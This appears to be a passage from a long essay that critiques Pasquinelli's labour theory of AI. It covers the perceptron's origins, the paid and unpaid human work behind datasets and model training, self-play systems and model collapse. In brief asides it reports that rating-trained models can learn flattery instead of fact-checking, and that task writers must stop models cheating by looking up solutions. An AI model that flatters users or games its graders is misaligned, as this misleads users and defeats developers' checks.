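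Rosenblatt's motives are better evidence about the perceptron's layout than about its purpose, which they can't settle because inventors don't always understand why somebody pays for their work. In his book, he divides nerve cells into sensory neurons, which respond to the outside world, motor neurons, which control muscles and glands, and the associative neurons that connect them. The perceptron's photoreceptors, response units and association units closely match these three types, but they don't match any known arrangement of photo-interpreters.

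### The link with mental testing

According to Pasquinelli, the perceptron's mathematics came partly from psychometrics, the statistical measurement of mental abilities and personality. In the early twentieth century, the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one kind of test tend to do well on others, and explained this by a single factor, "general intelligence". Louis Thurstone later proposed up to seven separate abilities. In his 1935 book, *The Vectors of Mind*, he taught students to treat a person's scores as a list of numbers and to analyse many such lists at once.

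Suppose three students answer three questions on a scale from 1 to 5. Anna's answers are 5, 1, 4, Ben's are 5, 2, 4, and Clara's are 1, 5, 2. If each list gives the position of a point in space, Anna and Ben are 1 unit apart, while Anna and Clara are √(16 + 16 + 4) = 6 units apart. A psychologist might conclude that Anna and Ben have the same type of personality. The same calculation works for photographs. An image of 20 by 20 pixels is a list of 400 numbers, so it is a point in a space of 400 dimensions, where similar images tend to lie close together. Recognising a pattern then means finding a boundary that separates the points that fit the pattern from those that don't.

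Rosenblatt knew these techniques. Pasquinelli, drawing on research by Jonathan Penn, reports that in 1953 Rosenblatt gave two hundred Cornell students a questionnaire about their childhood and looked for clusters in their answers. He built a machine, the Electronic Profile Analyzing Computer, to help with the statistics. It could do in two seconds what took fifteen minutes on a desk computer. Nagy (2011) lists Rosenblatt's 1956 doctoral thesis, on "a New Technique for Multivariate Analysis", followed by the first perceptron report in January 1957.

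Pasquinelli infers that Rosenblatt "probably" noticed towards the end of his doctorate that tables of test scores looked like digital images. The perceptron would then be an example of a pattern Pasquinelli thinks is common in the history of automation, in which a tool for measuring a task becomes a machine for performing it. The guess is plausible, but Rosenblatt doesn't mention psychometrics in the preface, introduction or historical chapter of *Principles of Neurodynamics*, where he names more than a dozen influences and rivals in physiology, psychology, logic and computing. At a conference in 1958, as Pasquinelli also reports, Rosenblatt compared the mathematics of the perceptron to that of particle physics.

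The techniques also differ, because Spearman's method summarises the correlations in a set of scores and needs no correct answers, while the training rule above compares each response with a correct one. Both treat a list of numbers as a point in space, as mathematicians had done since the nineteenth century. Pasquinelli slightly misdescribes the boundary as an equation with 400 unknowns, one for each pixel. Each response unit of the Mark I had 512 adjustable weights, one for each association unit.

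To connect psychometrics to the division of labour, Pasquinelli cites the psychologist Lewis Terman, who wrote in 1919 that people with an IQ of 75 or below ordinarily belonged in unskilled work, and those between 75 and 85 in semi-skilled work. Intelligence tests could thus sort workers into the grades of skill that, under the Babbage principle, an employer should buy separately. In the concluding chapter that e-flux republished, Pasquinelli describes AI as having emerged from "the automation of the psychometrics of labor and social behaviors".

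This is true of some psychometrics, but Rosenblatt was studying students' personalities, and nobody was going to use their answers about their childhood to assign them to jobs. The profile-analysing machine has a better claim to a place in the history of labour than the perceptron, because it took over some of the statistical calculations that psychology laboratories employed people, often women, to do by hand. Babbage had hoped to replace de Prony's clerks in much the same way.

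Rosenblatt may also have learned from psychologists who had little to do with testing. Dobson (2024) points to his connection with Eleanor Gibson, a psychologist at Cornell who studied how animals and children learn to perceive. She is best known for the "visual cliff", a transparent surface over an apparent drop. What the perceptron did is much closer to perceptual learning than to personality profiling.

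### Hayek's theory of mind

The economist Friedrich Hayek, best known for his defence of free markets, published a theory of the mind in 1952, *The Sensory Order*. He thought the mind works by classifying stimuli, grouping them according to the connections that experience has formed in the nervous system, and that this order arises without anything in the brain directing it.

Hayek described markets in a similar way. In a 1945 essay he compared the price system to "a system of telecommunications", because it lets producers adjust to events they know nothing about. A manufacturer who sees the price of tin rise will use less tin, whether the cause is a closed mine or a new use for the metal. Pasquinelli therefore sees Hayek's theory of mind as a sublimated version of market thinking, and as a route by which ideas about society entered the design of neural networks.

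Rosenblatt himself acknowledged Hayek's influence. In *The Perceptron* (Rosenblatt, 1958), he called the work of Hayek and the Canadian psychologist Donald Hebb the "most suggestive" for his theory. He took from them, and from the researchers Albert Uttley and Ross Ashby, the assumptions that a brain's wiring is largely random at birth, that activity changes this wiring, and that similar stimuli come to activate the same cells. Three years later he wrote that Hebb and Hayek had "heavily influenced" his basic approach.

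But he valued Hayek as a theorist of the brain. In 1958 he listed Hayek among those directly concerned with the biological nervous system, and complained that this group was too inexact to tell whether their systems would work. He doesn't mention markets there or in the historical chapter of his book, where he credits Hayek with treating recognition as a problem of classification.

The direction of influence within Hayek's own thought is also uncertain. Tarnoff (2025) recounts in *The Labor Theory of AI* that Hayek became interested in the brain as a young man, while working in a neuropathologist's laboratory in Zurich. That was long before he wrote the essay on prices, so his idea of the brain may have shaped his idea of the market as much as the reverse.

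Pasquinelli's own commitments raise a further difficulty. In the same chapter, he criticises the Marxist philosopher Alfred Sohn-Rethel for tracing abstract thought to the exchange of goods for money and neglecting production and the division of labour. But if neural networks owe their form to Hayek's market, they too owe it to exchange. Pasquinelli answers that every classification results from a social division of labour, so Hayek's networks also extend that division. This makes the claim very hard to refute, because it would apply to any classification, including a botanist's list of ferns.

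### Military money and missing workplaces

Ben Tarnoff, who reviewed the book for the *New York Review of Books* in March 2025, objects to treating the control of workers as central to computing. He argues that computing's core innovations met military needs. In the 1940s governments wanted computers to break codes, calculate angles for aiming artillery and do the mathematics for the hydrogen bomb. American companies later adapted the machines to business. Employers do use computers to discipline workers, he writes, but this is one use among many.

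Pasquinelli anticipates part of this. He points out that the US census of 1890 used Herman Hollerith's punched-card machines, half a century before the wartime computers, and that governments had long needed to process large amounts of information about their populations. He also warns that the perceptron's military origins should not distract from its place in the longer history of automation.

The two explanations are compatible in the case of the perceptron. The Navy wanted to automate photo-interpretation for a military reason, though photo-interpretation was still labour. People also broke codes and calculated firing tables before computers did. But if such cases are enough to confirm the labour theory, then the theory is only that computers took over tasks people used to perform, which hardly anyone would deny. The claim that the design came from how people divided those tasks is much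 bolder, and military funding does not support it.

Tarnoff's other complaint, that the book provides too little evidence, is more serious. He says a historian would have to look closely at how computers changed actual work to judge whether Babbage's ideas matter for later computing, but Pasquinelli instead moves from the factories of industrial Britain to a group of American researchers. Kohlbry (2024), in *Marc Kohlbry reviews The Eye of the Master*, makes a similar point about the chapter on the perceptron. He finds it interesting but says it doesn't concretely explain how relations between workers and employers drive the technology's development.

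Pasquinelli presents weaker evidence for the perceptron than exists for calculation. For calculation, there are de Prony's staff lists and worksheets, and a letter in which Babbage cites the workshop. Comparable evidence for the perceptron would include records of how naval photo-interpreters divided up their work, and some sign that Rosenblatt's team had studied them before deciding how to connect the units.

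### Resemblance and descent

Kohlbry also thinks Pasquinelli "somewhat undercuts" his own case by acknowledging that AI takes its form from neural networks, since this would mean AI was modelled on the nervous system rather than the workplace.

Pasquinelli argues that McCulloch and Pitts did more than copy nature. According to Omodeo's summary in *The Social Dialectics of AI*, they reinterpreted neurons by analogy with the electrical circuits that the engineer Claude Shannon had designed to carry out logical operations. Scientists had earlier compared the nervous system to the telegraph network. More generally, Pasquinelli writes that the cyberneticians, the post-war researchers who studied control in animals and machines, projected onto nature forms of organisation that were "already part of the division of labour" around them.

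The first part of this is convincing. By 1961 Rosenblatt could report that real neurons were far more complicated than on-off switches, with graded signals that interact before a cell fires. McCulloch and Pitts had kept the features that suited logic. But neither a circuit nor a telegraph line is a division of labour, so evidence that engineers saw the brain as a machine doesn't show that the machine came from the organisation of work.

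Pasquinelli's more general reply is that connectionism, the approach to AI that uses neural networks, is a response to the growing complexity of social relations. In the chapter on e-flux, he compares a simple assembly line to a list of if-then rules. Such rules work for a process with a few fixed steps, but a society, a market or a brain has so many independent parts that the list would become impossibly long. A network that adjusts itself to patterns works better. In the book, he says that such networks "can best mirror, and therefore best capture, social cooperation".

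This could explain why neural networks became useful to companies that deal with millions of drivers, shoppers and writers, but not where their design came from. A tool can suit a job without having come from it, and neural networks work for many things besides cooperation. The same methods can classify galaxies, which have no division of labour. Because the design fits almost any pattern, it shows little sign of having come from a particular way of organising work.

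Pasquinelli says that machine-learning models are "homologous" to industrial machines. In biology, the word implies common descent. A bat's wing is homologous to a human arm because both developed from the forelimb of a shared ancestor. It is only analogous to a butterfly's wing, which does the same job but has a separate origin. The evidence about the perceptron supports only an analogy. The reply therefore refutes the design claim as it applies to the architecture of neural networks.

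A version of the labour theory still holds for training. Pasquinelli calls machine learning "the automation of automation" because it automates part of the design of the machine itself. De Prony's experienced calculators had to break the formulas down into steps for the clerks. Nobody does this for a perceptron, because its training rule finds the weights. On this view, the labour theory applies to the trained weights but needn't apply to the layout of the units.

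Whether the weights come to reflect people's work depends on the examples. The operators' manual for the Mark I says that the machine could also sort patterns into its own classes without correction from a trainer, in which case the result would owe little to anyone's judgement about the pictures. But if a photo-interpreter marks which of a thousand aerial photographs contain a ship, each correction moves the weights towards her decisions, including those she couldn't have explained.

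## How much human work and knowledge goes into a present-day AI system?

The photo-interpreter who corrects a perceptron is one identifiable person, while a large language model learns from the writing of many millions of people and the paid work of many thousands more. The dependence claim therefore has much better evidence behind it than the design claim had for the perceptron. But a model can depend on people in different ways. It can depend on an archive of texts and pictures that people made in the past, usually for other reasons, and this archive would still exist if every data worker went on strike. It can depend on current paid labour, when companies hire people to write, rate and check. It can also depend on continued use by the public, whose questions and complaints give developers new material.

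### ImageNet and its labellers

*Towards Fairer Datasets* (2019) reports that ImageNet contains 14,197,122 pictures of 21,841 concepts. To get more varied pictures of each concept, Fei-Fei Li's team used several search engines and added related terms and translations to their searches. Search engines make mistakes, so paid workers then had to check the pictures.

The team's first plan was to have people do this in the laboratory. ImageNet's own slides contain the estimate that ended the plan. With 40,000 concepts, 10,000 candidate pictures for each, three checks per picture and a speed of two pictures a second, the job would take

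40,000 × 10,000 × 3 ÷ 2 = 600,000,000 seconds,

or about 19 years for one person who never slept. Instead, 49,000 workers from 167 countries did it on Mechanical Turk between 2007 and 2010. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) calls them "the AI revolution's unsung heroes".

Workers on ImageNet saw a concept's name, its definition, a link to Wikipedia and a set of pictures, and picked out the pictures that showed the concept. A picture was added once enough workers agreed. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) points out that workers could only confirm or reject the proposed label. Someone who saw that a "Burmese cat" was a Siamese could reject the picture but could not relabel it. Much of the knowledge in ImageNet therefore came from other people, such as the lexicographers who had sorted WordNet's concepts and the photographers who had captioned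 their own pictures.

Workers' pay and location varied between projects. *Visual Genome* (2016), a later collection with detailed descriptions of each picture, employed over 33,000 Mechanical Turk workers, about 93 per cent of them in the United States. It set prices so that someone working without a break would earn $6 to $8 an hour. Pasquinelli and Joler emphasise a division of labour that reaches into poorer countries, and mention workers in Venezuela and Brazil who taught German self-driving cars "how to see".

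Target prices are also a poor guide to what people earned, because workers spent unpaid time looking for tasks and doing work that customers rejected. Kotaro Hara and colleagues (2018), in *A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk*, used a browser extension to record 2,676 workers doing 3.8 million tasks. With unpaid time included, the median worker earned about $2 an hour, and only 4 per cent earned more than $7.25, the federal minimum wage. The workers had chosen to install the extension, so they may not have been typical.

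Workers complained about more than low pay. *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* (Kauffman, 2026) describes mass rejections of finished work and faulty algorithms that suspended accounts. The platform could also ban workers for sharing an internet address with a relative in the same house. Kauffman lived on this work for years and later helped to organise the workers.

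"Ghost work" includes labelling, but also stepping in while a service is running, for example to complete a texted pizza order that is too complicated for the software. Hamid Ekbia and Bonnie Nardi proposed the word "heteromation" for systems that look automatic but leave part of the job to other people, often for little or no pay. Pasquinelli and Joler call automation a myth, because machines "constantly call for human help". This is true of the pizza service but not of a program trained on ImageNet, which has required no work from the labellers since 2010, although it depends on their labels.

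### The text in the archive

According to Contrary Research, which analyses technology companies for investors, language models begin training on unlabelled text, so laboratories now rely less on large labelled datasets and human work has moved to the later stages of training.

The first stage requires an enormous amount of text. Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) reports about 36 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If a token is about three-quarters of a word, somebody reading 250 words a minute for eight hours every day would need more than 600,000 years to read it all. Other models generated some of this text, but people wrote most of it. In *The Fetish of Autonomy*, the geographer Kirk lists Reddit threads, Wikipedia entries, news articles and books among the sources for GPT-4, and calls them repositories of dead labour. Almost none of the writers worked for an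 AI company, and most received nothing from one.

Developers then filter the text, since much of the web is spam or repetition. Software does nearly all of this, but somebody has to define what good text looks like. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown et al., 2020) describes how OpenAI trained a classifier for GPT-3 to prefer web pages that resembled a set of better ones. Many of the better pages were ones that Reddit users had linked to and voted for, without knowing that they were helping to select training text for a language model. The filtering reduced 45 terabytes of compressed text to 570 gigabytes.

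### Example answers, ratings and safety work

A model that has only learned to continue text is not very useful as an assistant. It may follow a question with more questions, because questions often come in lists. Developers therefore pay people to write good answers for the model to imitate, and then to compare several of the model's answers and pick the best. A separate model learns to predict these preferences, and developers use its predictions to train the original model further.

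A small number of people can make a large difference at this stage. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes training that relied on about 40 contractors. People preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The contractors taught the smaller model what people wanted from an answer. It had already learned English, grammar and geography from the archive.

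The work soon became an industry. *Feeding the machine*, a December 2025 feature, reports that Surge AI, one of the largest suppliers, paid workers around $30 an hour and took in more than $1 billion in 2024, while its rival Scale AI took in $870 million. Workers have sued both companies in California, alleging that they were owed wages and wrongly treated as independent contractors.

Some of the worst-paid work concerned safety. Kirk cites a 2023 *Time* investigation, which found that OpenAI had used Sama, a contractor in Kenya whose workers earned as little as $1.32 an hour. They read descriptions of murder, sexual abuse and suicide so that ChatGPT would not reproduce such material.

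### Experts and practice tasks

People often prefer an answer because it sounds good, so a model trained on their ratings can learn to tell users that they have made an excellent point instead of learning to check its facts. A computer can run code to test whether it works, but no such test exists for an advertisement or a financial analysis. AI companies have therefore paid professionals billions of dollars to write detailed standards for good work in their fields.

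The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026) describes how a writer it calls Katya came to produce training data. She had moved from journalism into content marketing, then lost that work to AI. An AI interviewed her for Mercor, a company that hires professionals to produce such data, and she agreed to have monitoring software on her computer. With several hundred others, she made up questions that users might ask a chatbot, wrote an ideal answer to each, and listed the many criteria such an answer should meet. Each task took hours, and other workers then reviewed the results. Nobody told her whose model it was for. She liked the work, but the project stopped after two days, and a few days later a manager said it was cancelled.

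Laboratories also buy practice environments, such as an imitation of Excel or of a company's sales software. Barber and Denain, writing for the research group Epoch AI, gathered information from 18 people in this business. An environment comes with tasks, each with an instruction and a grader. The model might have to make a table of revenue by region from raw sales figures, and the grader compares the table with a correct one. The model tries the task many times, and training makes whatever it did in the successful attempts more likely. The model can learn from a task if it succeeds in 2 attempts out of 64, but not if it always fails or always succeeds, because it learns from the difference between successful and failed attempts. Whoever writes the task therefore has to get the difficulty right, and must also prevent cheating, such as looking up the solution.

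A task usually costs $200 to $2,000. A copy of a simple website costs around $20,000, and one interviewee estimated that a good copy of a complex product such as Slack costs about $300,000. Several interviewees found it harder to check experts' work than to find the experts, especially to make sure that the experts had not asked a language model to do it.

In his Deutscher lecture, Pasquinelli describes tiny jobs as the raw material of AI: "microtasks are what AI models extract and microtasks are what they automate". This description fits ImageNet, where a worker spent a fraction of a second on each picture, but it fits Katya's job poorly. The interviewees also expect demand to grow for tasks in which a model completes a long piece of work from beginning to end.

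### Has cheap labelling disappeared?

The money has moved towards specialists. Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). That averages about $133 each. In Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, an interviewer says that Mercor's annualised revenue had grown from $1 billion to $2 billion in about four months. Recruiters were offering civil rights lawyers $400 an hour in October 2026, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026).

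These jobs are often insecure. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes a workforce of laid-off professionals, underemployed writers and new graduates, who may earn $150 an hour and still be easily dismissed. After one worker, Katya, lost her project, she received another offer at 6.30 on a Sunday evening, with an introductory meeting 45 minutes later. She accepted and worked until she had to sleep.

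Not everyone with specialist knowledge earns a specialist's pay. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* compares the rates that platforms advertise to people in the United States. On 4 December 2026, the median advertised rate for work in law, medicine and finance was $300 an hour at Surge AI and $24 at Volga Partners. Babbage treated pin-makers' wages as a measure of their skill, which was doubtful then and is just as doubtful now, given so wide a gap within one broad field.

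It is harder to tell what has happened to simple labelling. Amazon closed Mechanical Turk, which once had more than 500,000 registered workers, on 30 September 2026. *'Losing a piece of my life'* (Schlosser, 2026) found nostalgia and anxiety on the workers' forums. AI was taking over some of the simple tasks done there, but Amazon gave no specific reason for the closure (TechRepublic, *Amazon Mechanical Turk to Shut Down Sept. 30 After 21 Years*, 2026). Customers also used the site for surveys and academic research, and could take their labelling to other companies. Kauffman insists that the workers' labour is "still needed", though her examples are mostly of past work. The leading laboratories now spend heavily on expert work, but one old platform's closure doesn't show that the total amount of cheap labelling has fallen, especially in countries such as Kenya, India and the Philippines.

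### What the public contributes

People also supply data without being hired. Casilli (2025), in *Digital Labor and the Inconspicuous Production of Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of reCAPTCHA, which asks website visitors to prove they are human by picking out objects in photographs. Their answers have helped to train Google's image recognition and Waymo's self-driving cars. Casilli prefers "inconspicuous production" to "invisible work" because millions of people can see this activity but don't think of it as work.

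AI systems often combine paid and unpaid contributions. On Katya's second project, Mercor paid her to assess conversations between a chatbot and unpaid users, many of whom seemed to be people in Malaysia and Vietnam practising their English. Companies can also turn what users do into practice tasks, as Barber and Denain say of Cursor, a maker of programming tools.

This kind of dependence is the easiest to exaggerate. A finished language model copied onto an offline computer will be as good at tasks such as arithmetic and Latin next year as it is today. Pasquinelli is right that a model needs fresh data to keep up with changes such as new laws and slang. But developers can also get that data from newspapers or paid writers, so they don't strictly need it from their own users, although users are a cheaper source.

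The same test counts against the strongest claims that AI depends on people. Jacobin's *The Sorcerer’s Apprentice Problem in the Age of AI* describes AI as "still wholly dependent on human labor to function". That is true of Neo, the household robot in the article's photograph, while an operator is steering it remotely. But the model on the disconnected computer needs only the people who keep the electricity on, as a refrigerator does. It depended on writers and raters while it was being made, and the company would probably need them again to produce a better model.

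### Is human work the source of the ability?

Pasquinelli and Joler call data "the first source of value and intelligence" and place algorithms second. This is a stronger claim than saying that data is necessary, because an input can be necessary without being the source of the result.

Spending suggests a different order. Barber and Denain cite a report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion in a year on practice environments, and a projection that OpenAI would spend around $19 billion in 2026 on computing for research and development. These are plans of two different companies, but the gap is wide. It is much narrower for a single task. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* assumes that a model makes 64 attempts at a task, that each attempt takes 500,000 tokens at $15 per million, and that developers use the task in five training runs:

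64 × 0.5 × $15 × 5 = $2,400.

That is somewhat more than the price of an expensive task. Mechanize sells tasks, and a high figure for computing makes good tasks seem cheap by comparison.

Prices are a poor guide to importance. An airline may spend more on fuel than on pilots, but it can't fly without either. The archive is an extreme example because developers took most of it without paying, so its low cost is no measure of how much it contributes.

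Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained a new model, Chinchilla, with the same amount of computing as an older one, Gopher. Chinchilla was a quarter of the size but was trained on more than four times as much text, and it did better on a wide range of tests, so the extra text helped more than a bigger network did. Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, examined models from 2012 to 2023 and found that better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. The growth in computing itself contributed even more to the improvement.

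Such findings don't translate into percentages of credit. If a field is 20 metres wide and 30 metres long, nobody can say how many of its 600 square metres come from the width. Data, algorithms and computing combine in a similar way. Most of Wikipedia already existed in 2012, but nobody could have made a modern chatbot from it with the methods and chips of the time.

The archive, unlike the chips, explains which abilities a language model has. A model trained on no Welsh text won't write Welsh, however many processors its developers buy. A model can answer some questions about contract law because lawyers and students wrote about contracts. In this sense human work is the source of most of the knowledge in a language model, and the critics are right to insist on it. An opponent can accept this and reply, as before, that a child's knowledge also comes from other people.

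Practice tasks also make it harder to say how much of a system comes from human work. When a model completes a task after dozens of failures, it uses what it has learned from people's writing, and somebody wrote the task and the grader. But perhaps nobody, including whoever wrote the task, had written down the method that worked.

Kirk replies to all such comparisons that servers and algorithms are dead labour too. People built them, but people also built every bridge and tractor, so this makes AI no more dependent on labour than other machines. He also disagrees with Pasquinelli's view that workers will always be needed, and can imagine an AI capable of doing even the ghost work.

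### How much of this is labour?

How much labour goes into a language model depends greatly on how broadly one defines the word, and Pasquinelli defines it broadly. If "labour" means paid work for AI companies, it consists of the answers, ratings, standards and tasks. If it includes culture and everyday behaviour, almost the entire archive counts too.

Casilli offers some good reasons for counting unpaid work as well as paid work. Companies have long had customers do jobs that employees used to do, such as assembling furniture or printing tickets, and the job is the same whether or not it is paid. Feminists made a similar argument about housework. reCAPTCHA is a strong example because a visitor who marks the traffic lights in a photograph does the same work as a paid labeller, at a company's request and for its benefit.

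A holiday photograph is a much weaker example of labour than work done on Mechanical Turk. The person who took it was not following anyone's instructions and wanted a picture of the beach. It may end up in a training set, but a contribution is not necessarily labour. Pasquinelli makes a broader claim in his lecture, that "all knowledge is a division of labour at large". By that definition, any model trained on human knowledge depends on the division of labour, and no discovery about the workers on Mechanical Turk could change that.

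The narrower meaning also preserves the distinction between contributors who can still withhold their work and those who can't. Katya and her colleagues could refuse the next project together, and the laboratory would have to wait or offer more. Someone who explained on a forum in 2009 how to replace a car's brake pads can't bargain this way, because they have already given their explanation.

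## Can AI do without human data and know-how?

In 2020 Pasquinelli and Joler made a prediction that lets us test the dependence claim directly. They argued that machine learning can improvise "only within the logical boundaries that are set by the training data". On this view, a model trained on paintings can detect the painters' styles and vary them at random, but it can only imitate the past. They also argued that models can't recognise something that appears for the first time, such as a new joke or an unusual obstacle on the road. They called these failures "the regeneration of the old" and "the undetection of the new".

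If they were right, people would always have to supply whatever was new. They may not have meant the limit to be absolute, since the same essay describes machine intelligence as extrapolation "beyond known data boundaries", often with a high risk of error. The hardest cases for the dependence claim are systems that learn without human examples and systems that solve problems no person has solved.

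### Learning Go from the rules alone

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in March 2016. It had first learned to imitate moves from human games, then improved by playing against itself. In *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017), David Silver and colleagues presented a successor, AlphaGo Zero, which was trained without any human games.

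The programmers supplied the rules, a method for scoring a finished game, and a neural network with random parameters. For any position, the network returned a probability for each possible move and a forecast of the result, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. Before each move, the program ran 1,600 simulations of how the game might continue, using the network to decide which moves to explore. This search usually found a better move than the network alone would have picked.

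The program's own games then became its training data. The learning algorithm moved the network's probabilities closer to the search's choices and its forecasts closer to the actual results. If the network forecast 0.2 for a player who then lost, and a loss is scored as −1, the squared error is (−1 − 0.2)² = 1.44. An adjustment that lowers the forecast to −0.5 reduces the error to 0.25. A better network improves the search, which then provides better moves for the network to imitate.

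After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to 0. A larger network, trained for 40 days on 29 million games, won 89 games out of 100 against AlphaGo Master, a program that had beaten top professionals 60–0 online. For comparison, Silver's team also trained a network on human games. That network predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but it played worse. AlphaGo Zero found many of the standard human corner sequences, and later preferred some that people hadn't known.

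The program did not need the know-how that Go players had built up over more than two thousand years, but it did need the rules, which people had invented, and the engineers' know-how about networks and search. The 2020 limit could be defended by counting the self-played games as training data, since the program then stayed within the boundaries of its data. But those games are not a record of human work, so the limit, read this way, does not support the dependence claim.

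Few jobs are like Go, which has complete rules and a definite winner, and which a computer can easily play millions of times. A company can't let a program learn to run its accounts office through millions of attempts, because the program's mistakes would affect real suppliers.

### Answers that a computer can check

Mathematics and programming resemble Go in that a computer can often check whether an answer is right. The Chinese company DeepSeek used this in January 2025 to train a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The engineers started with a language model that had already trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of text, and gave it problems to solve. A simple program compared each final answer with the known one, or ran the model's code against a set of tests. Nobody wrote example solutions or rated the intermediate steps.

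As with the practice tasks that laboratories buy, the model learns from the difference between its successful and failed attempts. Suppose it makes 16 attempts at a problem and 4 are correct. If a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one 0, the average is 0.25. The standard deviation, which measures how widely the points are spread, is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each correct attempt gets a weight of (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 ≈ 1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 ≈ −0.58. These weights determine how strongly training encourages or discourages the steps in each attempt.

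On the 2024 AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for school students, the model's score rose from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent. Its attempts became longer, and it began to go back over earlier steps, although DeepSeek had not given it examples of this. But its reasoning was hard to read and switched between languages. For the version meant for the public, DeepSeek added thousands of examples that were easier to read and that human annotators had helped to prepare.

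Reinforcement learning may not give models new abilities. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yang Yue and colleagues (2025) gave models hundreds of attempts at each problem. With that many attempts, models without this training solved at least as many problems as models with it. This suggests that the training mostly made the models use successful methods more often, and that the methods came from human writing.

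That supports the dependence claim less than it seems to. Suppose a proof needs ten difficult steps in a row, and the original model finds each step once in 100 attempts. It would find the whole proof once in 100¹⁰ attempts, which in practice means never. If training raises the chance of each step to one in two, the model will find the proof about once in a thousand attempts. The steps may all come from the archive, even though no person or machine could have got the proof out of it before.

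The problems DeepSeek trained on still came from people. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), Andrew Zhao and colleagues had a model write its own problems. It might write a program that returns the second-largest number in a list. Given the list 4, 9, 2, 7, the program returns 7. The model can then practise predicting the output from the program and the list, finding a list that produces 7, or reconstructing the program from a few examples. The computer checks each answer by running the code. The model gets a larger reward for writing harder problems, but none for problems it can never solve. If it solves a problem in 2 attempts out of 8, its reward for writing that problem is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75.

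The researchers supplied one trivial program to start with. On tests of mathematics and programming, their best small model did slightly better on average than similar models trained on tens of thousands of problems chosen by people. It had learned programming from human code, but it needed no further problems from people to improve.

How answers are checked matters more than where the problems come from. In *R-Zero* (2025), Chengsong Huang and colleagues tried to do without an external check. One copy of a model wrote questions, another answered each of them several times, and the most common answer counted as correct. The model's scores improved, but as the questions became harder over three rounds, the share of these "correct" answers that really were correct fell from 79 to 63 per cent. When a computer checks answers by running code, a wrong answer doesn't count as correct just because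 it is common.

### Data without people

The Marxist scholar James Steinhoff draws a very different conclusion from synthetic data than Pasquinelli does. In *Toward a political economy of synthetic data* (2022), he argues that companies are investing in it partly because the public and regulators resist the recording of people's behaviour. The deeper reason, in his view, is that capital tends to become independent of people wherever possible, and data that no longer come from human subjects help to automate the making of automatic machines.

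A company that develops self-driving cars, for example, needs pictures of children running into the road at dusk. Such events are rare, and nobody can stage them safely. A simulator can produce ten thousand versions with different coats, streets and weather. It also replaces the people who label pictures, because the software that put the child in the scene already has her exact outline.

People still have to build the simulator, and it contains only what they thought to include. If nobody thought of a child on roller skates, the car may first encounter one on a real street, which is the kind of failure Pasquinelli and Joler had in mind. Synthetic data therefore reduces the dependence on people but does not end it. But if a company needs fifty engineers to build a simulator instead of recordings of everyone who drives, millions of drivers lose whatever bargaining power their data gave them.

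### Model collapse

Pasquinelli answered this kind of argument in his Deutscher lecture by pointing to model collapse, the decline of models that train on the output of earlier models. He called it "a tangible analogy and evidence for the crisis of automation". In his view, it shows that AI will always need living labour to supply it with original material.

He relies on an experiment by Ilia Shumailov and colleagues, *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). They took a small language model with 125 million parameters and trained it further on Wikipedia articles. The model then generated a dataset of the same size, and they trained the next model on that instead of the articles. They repeated this for several generations. The later models overproduced common phrases, lost rare ones and added mistakes of their own. The ninth generation continued a passage about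 English church architecture with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

A calculation shows why rare things disappear. Suppose a word makes up 1 per cent of a text, and a model reproduces its frequency perfectly. The chance that the word is missing from 100 words of the model's output is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. If it is missing and the next model learns only from those 100 words, neither that model nor any model that learns only from its output will ever use the word. Larger samples slow this loss but can't reverse it.

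The experiment had a second version, in which every generation also trained on 10 per cent of the original articles. The decline was then only minor. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) followed this up in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, where they added each generation's output to the existing data instead of replacing it. For a simple statistical model they could calculate the result exactly. If the first generation's error is 1, replacing the data makes the error grow to *n* after *n* generations. Adding to the data keeps it below

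1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … ≈ 1.64,

however many generations follow. After ten generations, the error is 10 with replacement and at most about 1.55 with addition. They found the same pattern in experiments with language models, pictures and molecules.

Mixing doesn't remove every problem. In *Strong Model Collapse* (2024), Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues showed that even a small share of poor synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. Developers therefore have good reason to be careful about what they add and to keep the old archive, and nothing prevents them from keeping it.

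Pasquinelli goes further than this evidence allows when he says that language models are "increasingly struggling to generate consistent outputs" because of model collapse. Alibaba deliberately included generated text in Qwen3's training data, and models have improved greatly since his lecture. He is more convincing about the economic effect. He expects companies to look eagerly for text from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, which can't contain ChatGPT's output.

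AlphaGo Zero is the best evidence that automation need not lead to model collapse. It improved by training only on millions of its own games. The rules of Go determined who won, so each game gave the network information it didn't already contain. The models in the collapse experiments had no such check, because each learned from whatever the previous one had written, good or bad.

### A proof from October 2026

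AlphaGo Zero shows only that a program can do without human examples in a game. Mathematics is a better test of the 2020 limit, because nobody has solved its open problems. On 18 October 2026, an OpenAI model proved the local smoothing conjecture, which is about how waves focus.

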